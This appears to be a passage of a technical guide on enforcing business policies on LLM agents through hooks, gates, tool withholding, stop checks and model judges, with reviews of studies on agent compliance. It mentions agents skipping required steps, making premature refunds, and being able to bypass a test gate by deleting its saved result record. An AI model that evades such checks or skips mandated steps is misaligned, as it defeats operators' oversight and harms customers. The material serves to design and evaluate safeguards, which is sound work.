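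*JSONSchemaBench* (2025), by contrast, found that constrained decoding improved results by up to about 4%, even on school maths problems, where the output needs little structure. Constrained decoding therefore doesn't seem to inevitably cause the harm found in the earlier study. A schema that puts the reason before the decision avoids at least one cause of that harm.

Current reasoning models usually work through a problem in free text before they write the constrained part, which should make a strict format less harmful, but neither study tested this on current models. OpenAI recommends always using strict mode for tool calls, but warns that with complex custom grammars, which are more detailed rules for what text a tool will accept, a model can produce very long or repetitive output that is valid but wrong. OpenAI suggests simplifying the grammar, explaining it in the tool's description,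 or letting the model reason for longer.

### Checking a call against the record

The refund gate needs a record of earlier entitlement checks, which the following pseudocode keeps and reads before each refund. The command `block` stops the call and returns its message to the model.

```
after check_entitlement(order) returns result:
    record[order] = result

before issue_refund(order, amount) runs:
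    check = record.get(order)
    if check is missing:
        block("No entitlement check for this order. Run check_entitlement first.")
    if not check.entitled:
        block("This order does not qualify for a refund.")
    if amount > check.limit:
        block("The amount is above the limit for this order.")
    allow()
```

Suppose a customer asks for $60 back on order 4417 after an outage, and the model immediately requests the refund. The gate looks up order 4417 and finds no record of an entitlement check. It blocks the request, so the payment system never receives it, and returns a message that the model must run the check first.

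The model then runs the check, which shows that the order qualifies for a refund of up to $60. The harness writes this result to the record. When the model requests the refund again with the same order number and amount, the gate finds the check there, confirms that $60 is within the limit, and allows the call.

The two requests were identical, but the record had changed between them. The gate is still deterministic, because the record is one of its inputs. The record is organised by order number, so a check on another customer's order wouldn't have helped.

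The gate doesn't control what the model does after a rejection, so the model could run the check, give up, or tell the customer that refunds are impossible. A rejection message that identifies the missing step makes the right response more likely, but a message can also lead to a wrong one. If it included the limit, for example, the model might pay that amount, as sometimes happened in Stettler and colleagues' over-limit test.

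A real version would need a few more lines of code. It should delete the record of the check once the refund succeeds, so that it can't be used to justify a second one. It should also reject checks that are too old. Because a model can request several calls at once, the harness also has to prevent two simultaneous refunds from using the same check.

#### The gate as a hook

In Claude Code, this gate would take two hooks. One runs after the entitlement tool and saves the result. The other runs before the refund tool, reads the saved result, and blocks the call with exit code 2 if the check is missing. Exit code 1, which most programs use to signal failure, normally doesn't block the call, so a hook that follows that convention would usually let the refund go ahead without the check.

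If several hooks match the same call, they all run, and the most restrictive result applies. Hooks in settings files also cover subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts. A block holds even in the mode that skips all permission prompts. The one exception is that a type of plugin called a mod can approve a call that a hook has blocked, but only on machines without centrally managed settings and outside Team and Enterprise logins.

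The filter has to match the tool's name exactly, including capitalization. A filter that contains only an external server's name matches none of that server's tools, so the gate would never run. A developer can catch this mistake by requesting a refund that the gate should reject.

The agent must also be unable to change the record. nader uses the same two-part design for software tests. One script runs the tests after each edit and saves the result, and another stops the agent from finishing if the last run failed. But in the scripts as printed, the agent could delete the saved result with an ordinary shell command, and the second script lets the agent finish if it finds no result. A refund record is safer in a database that only the tools can write to.

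#### Rule languages and generated checks

Companies with many such rules may not want to write a separate script for each. AgentSpec, a rule language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun published in 2025, gives every rule the same three parts: the event that triggers it, the condition to check, and what to do if the condition is met. A refund request would trigger the refund rule, which would stop the action if the entitlement check were missing. A rule can also refer the decision to a person, run another action first, or have the model reconsider. The guarantee is the same as in the pseudocode, but a reviewer can read all the rules in one place.

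Someone still has to translate the written policy into rules. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, give that job to a model. From a request in ordinary language and a description of the agent, the model writes a policy function, which is the code for the gate, and a set of formal conditions that the function must satisfy. The system then improves both in three stages:

1. It looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user to resolve them. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible interpretation itself.
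2. It generates test cases and revises the code until the code passes or reaches a maximum number of attempts.
3. It passes the code to Nagini, a program that tries to prove mathematically that the code meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the model for another revision.

The proof takes the form {C_pre} p {C_post}, which means that if the conditions C_pre hold before the policy function p runs, the conditions C_post will hold when it ends. For the refund rule, C_post could be that the function allows a refund only if its inputs include a successful check and an amount within the limit. The proof covers every input that satisfies C_pre, including those nobody thought to test.

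The proof shows that the code matches the conditions, but the conditions may not match the company's policy. A model wrote both the code and the conditions, so if it misunderstood the policy, it could make the same mistake in each, and the proof would still succeed.

Another gap appears when the agent is running. The policy function needs inputs such as the order number and the result of the check, and in the researchers' experiments a model extracted these from the agent's data. If the model wrongly reports that a check took place, the proven code will correctly apply the rule to false information. A refund gate that takes its inputs directly from the tool records avoids this problem.

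### Withholding a tool

The harness can leave the refund tool out of the model's list of tools until the entitlement check has succeeded. The code for this runs before each request to the model, not after the model proposes a call.

OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting limits the model to some of its tools while keeping the full list in the request, so OpenAI can still reuse the cached prompt. An Anthropic beta feature adds or removes tools during a conversation without changing earlier messages.

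Withholding a tool until a check succeeds is simple to reason about, but it is less precise than a gate. Once a successful check on one order makes the refund tool available, the model can try to use it on a different order. The harness could remove the tool again after each refund, but it can only distinguish the two orders by checking the tool call's arguments.

The model may also not know why the tool is missing. With a gate, the model learns which step to take, but a model with no refund tool may tell the customer that it can't give refunds. The developer can prevent this by stating in the prompt that the tool will appear after the check.

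The harness should also refuse any call to a tool it hasn't made available. The model might still call a tool it saw earlier in the conversation. If the harness runs any function whose name matches the call, removing the tool from the list won't prevent the refund.

### Refusing to let the agent finish

Some required steps come last, such as adding a note to the customer's file after a refund, so there is no later action to gate. The harness can instead block the agent from ending its turn until it has added the note.

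Claude Code's Stop hook runs each time the model finishes responding. The hook could run a script that compares the refunds paid during the session with the notes on file. If a note is missing, the script prevents the model from stopping and returns the reason, which the model receives as its next instruction. Unlike the reminders in Salle and colleagues' harness, the script sends this message only when a note is missing.

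The Stop hook can't guarantee that the step will happen. If it blocks the agent from stopping eight times in a row and the model makes no tool call in between, Claude Code overrides it and ends the turn. Developers can raise this limit, which prevents a condition that can never be met from keeping the agent running forever. The hook also doesn't run if the user interrupts the agent or an API error ends the turn.

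Such a check runs at the end, so it only helps with problems that the agent can still fix. For example, the agent can add a missing note but can't take back an unchecked refund. In a customer chat, the harness should also hold back the final message until the check passes, or the customer may read a promise that the agent then has to correct.

### Asking a second model

Code can check whether a refund is below $500, but not whether a customer's complaint describes an outage or a change of mind. For the second kind of check, the harness can use another model, called a model judge.

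Claude Code supports this with prompt hooks. The developer writes a question, and Claude Code sends it with the details of the event to a Claude model, which returns a yes or no with a reason. If the model rejects a tool call, the turn ends by default, but the developer can have the reason sent back to the agent so that it can try something else. If the model answers no at the end of a turn, the agent keeps working unless the model reports that the condition in the question can never be met.

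A prompt hook bases its decision only on the data it receives. For a refund call, that may be little more than an order number and an amount, which isn't enough to assess a complaint. Claude Code also has agent hooks, which can read files and use other tools for up to 50 turns before deciding. These are experimental, and Anthropic recommends ordinary scripts for production use.

The customer messages that misled the agent can also mislead the judge if it reads them. The judge should therefore decide as little as possible. In the refund example, code can check the record and the limit, so the judge needs to decide only whether the complaint describes an outage.

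### Guarantees and remaining risks

Most of these mechanisms can be combined. A refund agent might receive the policy automatically, have its refund calls checked against the record, and be unable to finish until it has added a note.

| Mechanism | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting text into the context | The text is there when the model responds | The model ignores it, or the text is too long and only a preview arrives |
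| Forcing a tool call | The model requests the tool | The arguments are wrong, or the model doesn't support forced calls |
| Constrained decoding | The output has every required field in a valid form | The values are false, or the schema leaves no way to express doubt |
| Gate with a record of earlier calls | The action doesn't run through the gated tool without the required step | The agent uses another route, changes the record or responds badly to the rejection |
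| Withholding a tool | The model can't use the tool before the precondition is met, if the harness also refuses unlisted calls | The model uses it on the wrong case once it is available |
| Check before finishing | The agent can't end its turn normally until the check passes or the harness reaches its limit | The harm has already happened, or an interruption or error ends the turn |
| Model judge | A second model assesses each case | The judge makes a mistake or lacks the information it needs |

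## Does making a model read something first change what it does?

Forcing a model to read a text puts the text in its context, but doesn't ensure that the model uses it or that the resulting action complies with it. Developers can confirm that the text was delivered by checking the log of what the harness sent, and can check compliance by comparing the agent's tool calls with the policy. Whether the model used the text is harder to observe, so researchers usually infer it by running the same tasks with and without the text and comparing the model's behaviour.

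### When the agent doesn't open the text

Much of the evidence comes from coding agents, because developers commonly give them instructions in two ways. A context file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, goes into the context automatically. A skill is a set of instructions that the agent sees only as a short description until it judges them relevant and opens them. Comparing the two is close to comparing required reading with optional reading.

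Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes such a comparison from January 2026. Vercel makes Next.js, a framework for building websites, and the engineer who ran the test works on it. He had a coding agent write programs with Next.js functions that were too new to appear in its training data:

| Set-up | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| Documentation in a skill | 53% |
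| Skill, plus an instruction to open it | 79% |
| Index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% |

When the agent could choose whether to open the skill, it didn't open it in 56% of cases. The pass rate didn't rise, so in the other 44% the agent either opened the skill mostly for tasks it could already do or gained little from reading it.

Instructing the agent to open the skill raised the opening rate to over 95%, but how well the agent then did the task depended on the wording. When told that it "MUST invoke the skill", the agent read the documentation first and then overlooked parts of the project. In one test it wrote the web page correctly but left out a required change to a configuration file. When told to explore the project first and then open the skill, it read the same documentation and got both right.

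The agent that passed 100% of the tests was given an 8 KB index of where to find each file, so it still had to open the right file itself. The setup guaranteed that the agent was told the documentation existed and where it was, but not that the agent read it. The index also included an instruction to prefer the documentation to what the model remembered from training, and the results can't separate the effect of the list from that of the instruction. The test suite was also probably small, since the published pass rates all fit a suite of 19 tests. In that case, the difference between 79% and 100% is four tests.

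Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, ran a larger comparison, with 84 tasks and three runs of each. The skills came from an existing benchmark and nearly spelled out the solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 35% of runs without any skills, 51% when it could choose which to open, and 55% when the researchers told it to open them all. When it could choose, it opened all the relevant skills in only 49% of runs. When the researchers mixed in unrelated skills, that share fell to 31% and the pass rate to 43.5%.

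Kimi K2.5 gained nothing from being told to open every skill. It passed 38.9% of runs when it could choose which skills to open and 38.5% when it was told to open them all. Kimi already opened skills in most runs, which is a simpler explanation than Liu and colleagues' view that opening a skill isn't the same as using it. Forcing a model to read a text raises its pass rate by roughly the share of runs in which it would have skipped the text, multiplied by how much the text helps in those runs. Kimi opened at least one skill in 86% of runs without being told to, and skills had raised its pass rate by 17 points overall, or about 20 points per run in which it opened one. Forcing it to read them in the other 14% would add about three points, which is too little to detect in 252 runs.

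For Claude, which opened nothing in 38% of runs, the same estimate gives a gain of about ten points, but the actual gain was four. Chance could explain the difference, or agents may skip a text more often on tasks where they need it less. Developers should find out how often their agent skips a text before forcing it to read.

### When the agent reads the policy but doesn't follow it

Stettler and colleagues measured what agents do when they have a policy but no gate enforces it. They used two stages of their outage case, with five trials for each of six models. In the first stage, the agent had to complete every step up to the offer of an extension. Agents with every tool available from the start retrieved the policy in all 30 trials but completed these steps in only 22.

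In the second, the customer had turned down the extension and was pressing for a refund. The policy required the agent to offer a service credit before giving a refund. The agents again retrieved the policy in all 30 trials, and they completed the procedure in 20. Only one trial included a premature refund, so nearly all the failures came from missing steps.

These agents were prompted to retrieve the policy and never skipped that step, so forcing them to read it would have changed nothing. A gate on the refund tool would have stopped the one early payment, but it wouldn't have produced the missing offers. For those, the harness would need to check that the offers had been made before letting the agent finish.

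Completion also depended on how the system divided the work. When a coordinating agent handed the case to a specialist agent, the system again retrieved the policy in all 30 trials but completed the procedure in only nine. With Skilder's product, it completed the procedure in 19. Because the product did no better than a plain list of tools, the company's commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result. With only 30 trials, though, the true completion rate for the plain list could be from about half to four fifths.

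Vercel's coding agent lacked facts and did much better once it could find them. The outage agents had the relevant facts in every trial but failed to act on them with tool calls. A forced read addresses the first problem, a lack of facts.

### When the text adds nothing new

A study published a month after Vercel's test seems to contradict it. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written context files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance. Model-generated files lowered it by two points on the same tasks and by half a point on 300 tasks from well-known projects, and these drops could also be chance. Both kinds of file raised the cost of running the agents by about a fifth.

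The files changed how the agents worked. Agents ran uv, a program for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't. They also ran more tests and searched more of the project. However, the finished code passed the tests about as often as before.

One reason is that the projects already contained most of the information. When the researchers deleted all other documentation, the generated files raised success by 2.7 points on average. Vercel chose functions that the model couldn't know about and saw a gain of 47 points. The two results are compatible if a text helps mainly when it supplies something the agent needs and wouldn't otherwise find.

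A second reason is that success in this study meant passing tests, which don't usually check whether the agent used the preferred package manager. For a developer who wants a step to happen every time, the figures for uv are more relevant than the success rate. They show that a line in a context file can establish a practice that agents almost never adopt by themselves, but not that agents will adopt it every time.

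*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code on 15 tasks and OpenAI's Codex on 17, three times each, with no context file, with the full file always in the context, or with a hint pointing to files the agent could open. Claude Code passed 53% of runs with no file, 56% with the full file and 56% with the hint. Codex passed 59%, 57% and 53%, respectively. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect, since it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a true difference of 30 points.

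Khatri's review of the near misses is more informative than the averages. In one, the agent had the right rule but connected the check wrongly. In another, its code was supposed to renew a login token before the token expired, but instead tried again after a failure. A page of project conventions wouldn't have prevented either mistake.

One file, which warned that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes, did change how Claude Code worked. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per run without the file, 2.4 times with the file in its context, and 1.7 times when it had the hint and could open the text itself. Khatri found this pattern only after looking through the results, and it comes from a handful of tasks in one project.

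A text can also help without supplying facts if it changes a habit that causes failures. In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) began every task by placing a short hand-written procedure in the context that told the agent to make a fresh, complete check before claiming to have finished. On 120 business workflows, the procedure raised the success rate of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 36% to 45% and that of GPT-6-Luna from 28% to 37%. On 75 customer-service tasks, the gains were only three and four percentage points, and on 18 command-line tasks, one model improved slightly while the other got slightly worse. The final check may have helped most on the business workflows because they counted as solved only if every detail of the final state was correct.

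### When the text makes things worse

Zhou and colleagues then tested three programs that add rules to such a procedure based on the agent's past mistakes. About half of the added rules were instructions to re-check work. Agents followed them and took more turns, which increased the text they processed by about 16%. Success rose by 0.1 points. The first instruction to check had helped on some tasks, but adding more of these instructions mostly led to more checking.

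Wrong instructions do more damage, because agents tend to follow them. *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals*, from the website builder Wix, compared agents that could read Wix's documentation with agents that had only skills. One skill told agents to build a component with a popular code library, although the project was set up for Wix's own. The agent built the component, discovered the mismatch and started again, using 94% more tokens than an agent working from corrected documentation. In another skill, a code example was missing one declaration, and the agent tried several variations until one worked, using 39% more tokens.

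On the tasks that involved these skills, agents with corrected documentation completed about 85%, and agents with skills completed 78%. On a second set of tasks, both groups completed 80%. These rates are weak evidence because the agents judged their own success and the team that ran the test writes the documentation. Wix also found that accurate skills cut token use by 30 to 50% on some tasks, so the problem was errors in the skills, not their format.

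Wix also reports that agents with official instructions were less likely to look for a simpler solution. Forcing agents to read the instructions makes this effect more consistent. If a refund policy contains last year's limit, an agent that always receives the policy will make the mistake every time, rather than only when it happens to read it. The harness should therefore fetch the policy from where the company maintains it, not from a copy.

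Irrelevant text can also hurt, though the evidence is thinner. When Liu and colleagues left only loosely related skills available, Kimi K2.5 passed 19.8% of runs, compared with 21.8% without any skills, and a large Qwen model fell from 20.5% to 19.7%. Differences this small may be chance. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* points to earlier studies in which models ignored material in the middle of a long context or lost track of the task among irrelevant documents, so there is some reason to take them seriously. <br>

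In the benchmarks that *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) cites, even relevant skills caused some tasks to fail that had passed before, though they raised the average pass rate.

### How much to insert, and when

For a policy of a page or two, the simplest choice is to insert the full text into the model's context, because the agent can't fail to open it. The agent may still waste effort rereading it. In the tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, GPT-5.1 mini searched for the context file and read it again, sometimes several times, although the text was already in its context. A sentence introducing the text as the complete current policy might prevent this.

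A longer document raises the question of how much the agent should see before it asks for more. Nakasuji (2026), in *Skill Blocks*, compared four arrangements on five benchmarks:

- the full document in every request
- a short core, with a tool for loading other sections
- a core and a catalogue of sections to choose from
- a core and a brief summary of every section, with the full text on request

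He detected no difference in the quality of the results, though he stresses that this doesn't prove the arrangements equal. They differed in how much text the model processed. On a set of 1,400 questions, the summaries cut the input by 27%, because the agent almost never needed the full sections. Strongly encouraging the agent to load a section before answering raised the input by 48%.

Unlike a catalogue, a summary can also contain the rule itself. A catalogue entry such as "refund policy: see file 12" helps only if the agent opens the file, while a summary such as "offer an extension, then a credit, and only then a refund of up to $500" gives the agent the order of the steps even if it doesn't.

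The harness can also wait to show the model a text until it becomes relevant. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, several agents, including OpenCode and Mistral Vibe, load a folder's instructions when they read a file in that folder. A support agent's harness could attach the refund rules to the result of every order lookup, so that they arrive just before the agent needs them.

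This arrangement works only if the agent accesses the right file or record. An agent that pays a refund without looking up the order never receives the rules, but a gate can prevent this by requiring it to read the record first. Security filters can also block the rules. The Hermes agent scans every context file for signs of prompt injection and blocks the whole file if it finds any, so a harmless policy containing a phrase that resembles an injection wouldn't reach the model. *Harness Engineering* describes these designs, but it is a study of source code, so it can't show whether agents comply better with rules delivered this way.

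In a long conversation, a rule at the start of the context may need repeating every turn. Once the context contains an example of the agent breaking the rule, stating it only at the start may not be enough. Lei and colleagues let an agent for personnel questions answer one disguised off-topic question, then sent it more off-topic questions without changing the system prompt. With Llama-3.3 70B, the agent's refusal rate fell from 69% to 3% for disguised questions and from nearly 100% to 53% for plainly off-topic ones.

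The harness can also reinsert a rule after compaction. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, a reminder at that point more than halved the number of sessions with deletions, but some sessions still had them.

### Making the model restate the rule

Some methods require the model to do something with the rule before it answers. Lei and colleagues tried two short additions to the end of each user message, neither of which makes the model restate the rule. P-ground tells the model to "forget the above text and focus on the system prompt" and then respond. Q-ground has the model rewrite the user's question in its simplest form before answering, which should remove misleading framing.

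The table shows the share of legitimate questions that the agents accepted and the share of disguised off-topic questions that they refused, in English:

| Model | Legitimate questions accepted: no addition / P-ground / Q-ground | Disguised questions refused: no addition / P-ground / Q-ground |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99% / 98% / 98% | 63% / 73% / 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97% / 57% / 82% | 37% / 94% / 71% |
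| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% / 98% / 91% | 4% / 85% / 37% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 85% / 86% / 89% | 24% / 97% / 73% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 74% / 37% / 93% | 18% / 69% / 19% |

With Llama and Qwen, adding one sentence made the agent refuse most disguised questions, where it had previously accepted most of them, and barely increased refusals of legitimate questions. With Gemini Flash-Lite and Gemma, the same sentence made the agent refuse about half or more of the legitimate questions. The wording may be part of the reason, since "the above text" includes the user's question. In Hindi, P-ground cut the share of legitimate questions that Mistral 24B accepted from 67% to 19%.

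These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may react differently. Still, a developer who tested only forbidden requests would have rated P-ground a success for every model in the table. So a reminder about refund rules needs testing on customers who are entitled to a refund as well as those who aren't.

*Attentive Reasoning Queries* (2025) presents a more structured method, built into Parlant, a framework for customer-facing agents. Before responding, the model answers prepared questions that target known agent mistakes. In the outage case, a developer might ask which remedies the customer has declined and which step the policy requires next. In the paper's own tests, this worked better than either free-form reasoning or no reasoning. The advantage was clearest when the agent had to reapply a guideline later in a conversation or avoid making up facts.

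*When Thinking Fails* (2025) offers some evidence on why free reasoning might be less effective. It measured attention, meaning how strongly a model draws on particular words in its context as it writes. When reasoning made a model worse at following instructions, its attention to the words that stated them was generally lower while it wrote the answer. When reasoning helped, attention to those words often rose. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the model should repeat the rule close to the point where it acts, not just think for longer.

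A developer can use a schema to make a model restate the applicable rule before it decides, by putting a required field for the rule before the field for the decision. What the model writes in the rule field may still be wrong.

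## How much does a check before an action improve compliance?

A check before an action, or gate, stops nearly all the violations it was designed to stop. In the direct comparisons published in 2026, agents that had only the written rule kept breaking it, and gates usually cut those violations to zero. The effect on task success varies much more. Two studies measured average gains of 7 to 12 percentage points in the share of successful runs on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Elsewhere, results ranged from large gains to large losses, depending on the task, the model and the gate.

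### A gate or a better prompt?

A fair test should compare a gate with both a good prompt and a careless one. Strands Agents' *How Steering Hooks Achieved 100% Agent Accuracy Where Prompts and Workflows Failed* describes one of the few tests that do. The engineer who ran it works on Strands, Amazon's toolkit for building agents.

The test used an agent that renews library books. Before a renewal, the agent had to check that the library hadn't recalled the book and look up the user's card number. Afterwards it had to send a confirmation. It also had to limit renewals to 30 days, use the user's real card number and stay positive about learning. The engineer built five versions:

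- one sentence telling the agent that it was a helpful librarian
- short instructions that summarised the rules
- a long written procedure that spelled out every step
- gates that checked each renewal against the record of earlier tool calls and told the agent what to fix
- a fixed graph in which specialised agents handled the parts of a renewal

In the gated version, a second model also judged the tone of replies, and policy software outside the agent enforced the 30-day limit. Each version ran 100 times in each of six scenarios:

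| Design | Runs passed | Input tokens per run | Output tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 15.7% | 1,870 | 401 |
| Short instructions | 82.5% | 2,329 | 430 |
| Written procedure | 99.8% | 9,879 | 459 |
| Gates with guidance | 100% | 3,346 | 598 |
| Fixed graph | 80.8% | 3,116 | 1,125 |

With short instructions, the agent failed 105 runs. In 43% of those, it renewed the book without checking its status, although the prompt prohibited renewing recalled books. In 40%, it skipped the confirmation. But it kept to the 30-day limit in all 100 runs where the user asked for 90 days. The limit applies to a number in a call the agent is already writing, while the status check is a separate step that it has to initiate.

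Small complications seem to have made skipped steps more common. In an ordinary renewal, the agent with short instructions failed 13 of 100 runs. It failed 43 when the user gave a wrong card number and 36 when the user asked it to be rude. Yet it used the wrong card or was rude in only about nine runs, so most of the other failures were probably missed checks and confirmations.

The graph passed 96.6% of the runs that involved a renewal. It failed 98 of the 100 runs in which the user only wanted to know which books they had, because it had no path for that question.

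Compared with short instructions, the written procedure improved compliance almost as much as the gates did, even without enforcement. The procedure failed in one run in 600, and the gates failed in none. If the two designs were equally reliable, a single failure would occur under the procedure half the time, so we can't tell from this test which is better. The difference in token use was clearer. The gated agent processed about a third as much input as the agent with the written procedure, because it received guidance only when it made a mistake, but it wrote 30% more output.

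#### What 600 clean runs show

A clean record also leaves room for failures that the test happened to miss. If an agent fails at a true rate p, and its runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 600 runs without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 0.5% on the failure rate. A library that renewed 10,000 books a month could still see 50 failures a month. The limit applies only to the mix of scenarios in the test. For any single scenario, with 100 runs and no failures, the limit is 3%.

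Reading a deterministic gate's code can give stronger assurance than a test, because a reader can work out what the gate will reject. It can also reveal gaps that the test missed. The renewal gate printed in the Strands Agents post requires a successful status check but ignores which book was checked. If a user asked to renew three books, one successful check would allow all three renewals. If the agent checked all three and found one recalled, the gate would block every renewal. The gate also compares card numbers only if the agent has looked up the real one, so an agent that skipped the lookup could use any number.

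None of the six scenarios tested a request for several books. The engineer also wrote the gates for the same four rules that the test scored, and the post doesn't name the model. The perfect score is good evidence that gates can enforce rules their author knows about, but little evidence of how they handle requests the author didn't expect.

### Violations that cause no error

A check before an action matters most when nothing else would reveal the mistake. Some tools run any correctly written request. For example, an airline's cancellation tool may confirm that a booking exists and then cancel it, even if the fare rules forbid it. The tool returns no error, and the agent tells the customer that everything went well.

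In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. In 78% of its failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. They call these silent policy violations. Having the agent retry after errors doesn't solve this, because there is no error to trigger a retry.

The researchers added four gates. One blocked cancellations that the fare, timing or insurance rules didn't allow, one checked baggage charges, and one prevented changes to the number of passengers. The fourth blocked changes to any record that the agent hadn't read in that session. Each gate compared the proposed call with the database and gave a reason for any rejection.

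| Model | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gain for gpt-4o-mini appeared again when the researchers repeated the experiment with new random seeds. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five attempts with gates, compared with 8% without them. The evidence for gpt-5.2 is weaker, because the researchers didn't repeat that experiment and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

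Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) have since obtained a similar result with the same model in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They wrote their own gates for the airline tasks in Datalog, a language for logical rules. Their system, FORGE, records an agent's messages and tool calls and checks each proposed action against that history. With FORGE, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 63.0% to 77.5%. The two teams used different gates and different simulated customers, so their similar results are fairly good evidence that the gain is real.

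Palumbo's team also tested two other models and the retail tasks, with four runs per task. Every agent kept the written policy in its prompt, with or without gates:

| Domain | Model | Success in one attempt: without / with gates | Success in all four: without / with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% / 86.0% | 64.0% / 72.0% |
| Airline | GPT-5.2 | 63.0% / 77.5% | 34.0% / 62.0% |
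| Airline | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% / 81.0% | 76.0% / 68.0% |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.4% / 89.0% | 77.2% / 78.9% |
| Retail | GPT-5.2 | 82.9% / 86.0% | 64.0% / 67.5% |
| Retail | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5% / 87.3% | 74.6% / 77.2% |

Adding a check before an action raised the average success rate on a single attempt by 6.8 points for the airline and 1.1 points for the retailer. The model with the weakest airline results gained the most, and the one with the strongest didn't gain at all.

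The small retail gain fits Reddy and colleagues' explanation that retail tools in τ²-bench already reject many forbidden requests, so a gate mostly repeats the tool's own check. When they added gates on eight retail tasks, the agent succeeded in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 40 without gates. That difference could be due to chance, and part of it came from a bug that made a gate block corrected requests. To find out whether a tool needs a gate, a developer can send the tool a forbidden request in a test system and see whether the tool rejects it.

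In both studies, the gains were also concentrated in tasks where a gate blocked an action. On the 26 airline tasks where this happened, gpt-4o-mini's success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose by five points, which could be chance. In the FORGE test, gates blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 airline task-model pairs. Success on those 33 rose by 31 points, enough to account for the whole average gain.

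The measured gain therefore depends heavily on the choice of test cases. When Reddy and colleagues counted only eight tasks they had selected for this kind of failure, the same gates produced a gain of 30 points instead of 12. A company that tests gates on a handful of known problem cases will get a figure closer to 30.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports a much larger gain for FORGE, under its earlier name PCAS, which raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% with no violations in the gated runs. Compliance presumably also required finishing the task, since the second figure would otherwise have been 100%. The October 2026 revision reports task success on τ²-bench, and its smaller gains, given above, are safer to rely on.

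### Getting the agent to take a missing step

The airline gates mostly stop forbidden changes, but gates can also make an agent go back and complete a step it skipped. The clearest example comes from a system that searches for links between drugs and health problems. Palumbo and colleagues required its agents, which ran on GPT-4.1, to register with a supervisor before querying the US Food and Drug Administration's database of drug labels.

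When the requirement was only in their instructions, the agents complied in none of 15 trials and made 40 unauthorised queries. When a gate on the database enforced it, they complied in all 15. The gate blocked 40 queries, each time returning a message about the missing registration, and the agents then registered and tried again. They reached the right conclusion in every trial with or without the gate, but the average trial took 67 seconds with the gate and 59 without it.

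In this case the agents could fix the problem with a single call. A longer sequence gives them more chances to go wrong. Stettler and colleagues tested a gate on the series of steps that had to come before a refund in their outage case, in two settings. In one, the agent had every tool from the start. In the other, which used Skilder's product, it first had to choose a role, such as first-line support, and received only that role's tools. Each row covers 30 trials, five for each of six models:

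| Setting | Premature refunds | Trials with a blocked refund | Trials with a valid refund after a block | Trials completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools, no gate | 9 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All tools, gate | 0 | 8 | 6 | 27 |
| Role-based access, no gate | 5 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Role-based access, gate | 0 | 12 | 8 | 24 |

The gate eliminated premature refunds in both settings, but its effect on task completion differed between them. With all tools available, the agents completed seven more trials when the gate was added. Five of those came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which went from failing every trial to passing every trial. Under role-based access, the agents completed one fewer trial. Haiku improved from three completed trials to five, but Ministral 3 14B fell from five to two.

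With five trials per model, these results can easily change if the test is repeated. The settings may also not be exactly comparable, because agents under role-based access attempted a premature refund in 12 trials with the gate and only five without it. The test does show that a blocked agent doesn't always recover, since in about a third of the trials with a block, the agent never went on to make a valid refund.

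An agent can also skip steps by giving up early. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested a check for this on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench. When the agent was about to transfer the customer or say that nothing more could be done, a second model compared the conversation with a list of troubleshooting steps. If a required step had not been completed, the harness discarded the message and showed the agent which steps remained.

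All eight models in the test improved. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 39.5% to 80.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 74.6% to 82.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. The system also checked changes to records, so the hand-off check may not account for all of the improvement. More worryingly, the gain disappeared when the researchers used a different model to play the customer, so an improvement with simulated customers may not carry over to real ones.

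### How often a gate is right

A gate that blocks the wrong calls can do as much harm as the agent's own mistakes. The usual measure is precision, the share of its blocks that were correct:

precision = correct blocks / all blocks

Reddy and colleagues compared every blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a block as correct if the reference solution also avoided that change, and as a false block if it made the change. They audited five gates, the four from their main test and one on basic-economy fares that they left out of it:

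| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Basic-economy rules | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |
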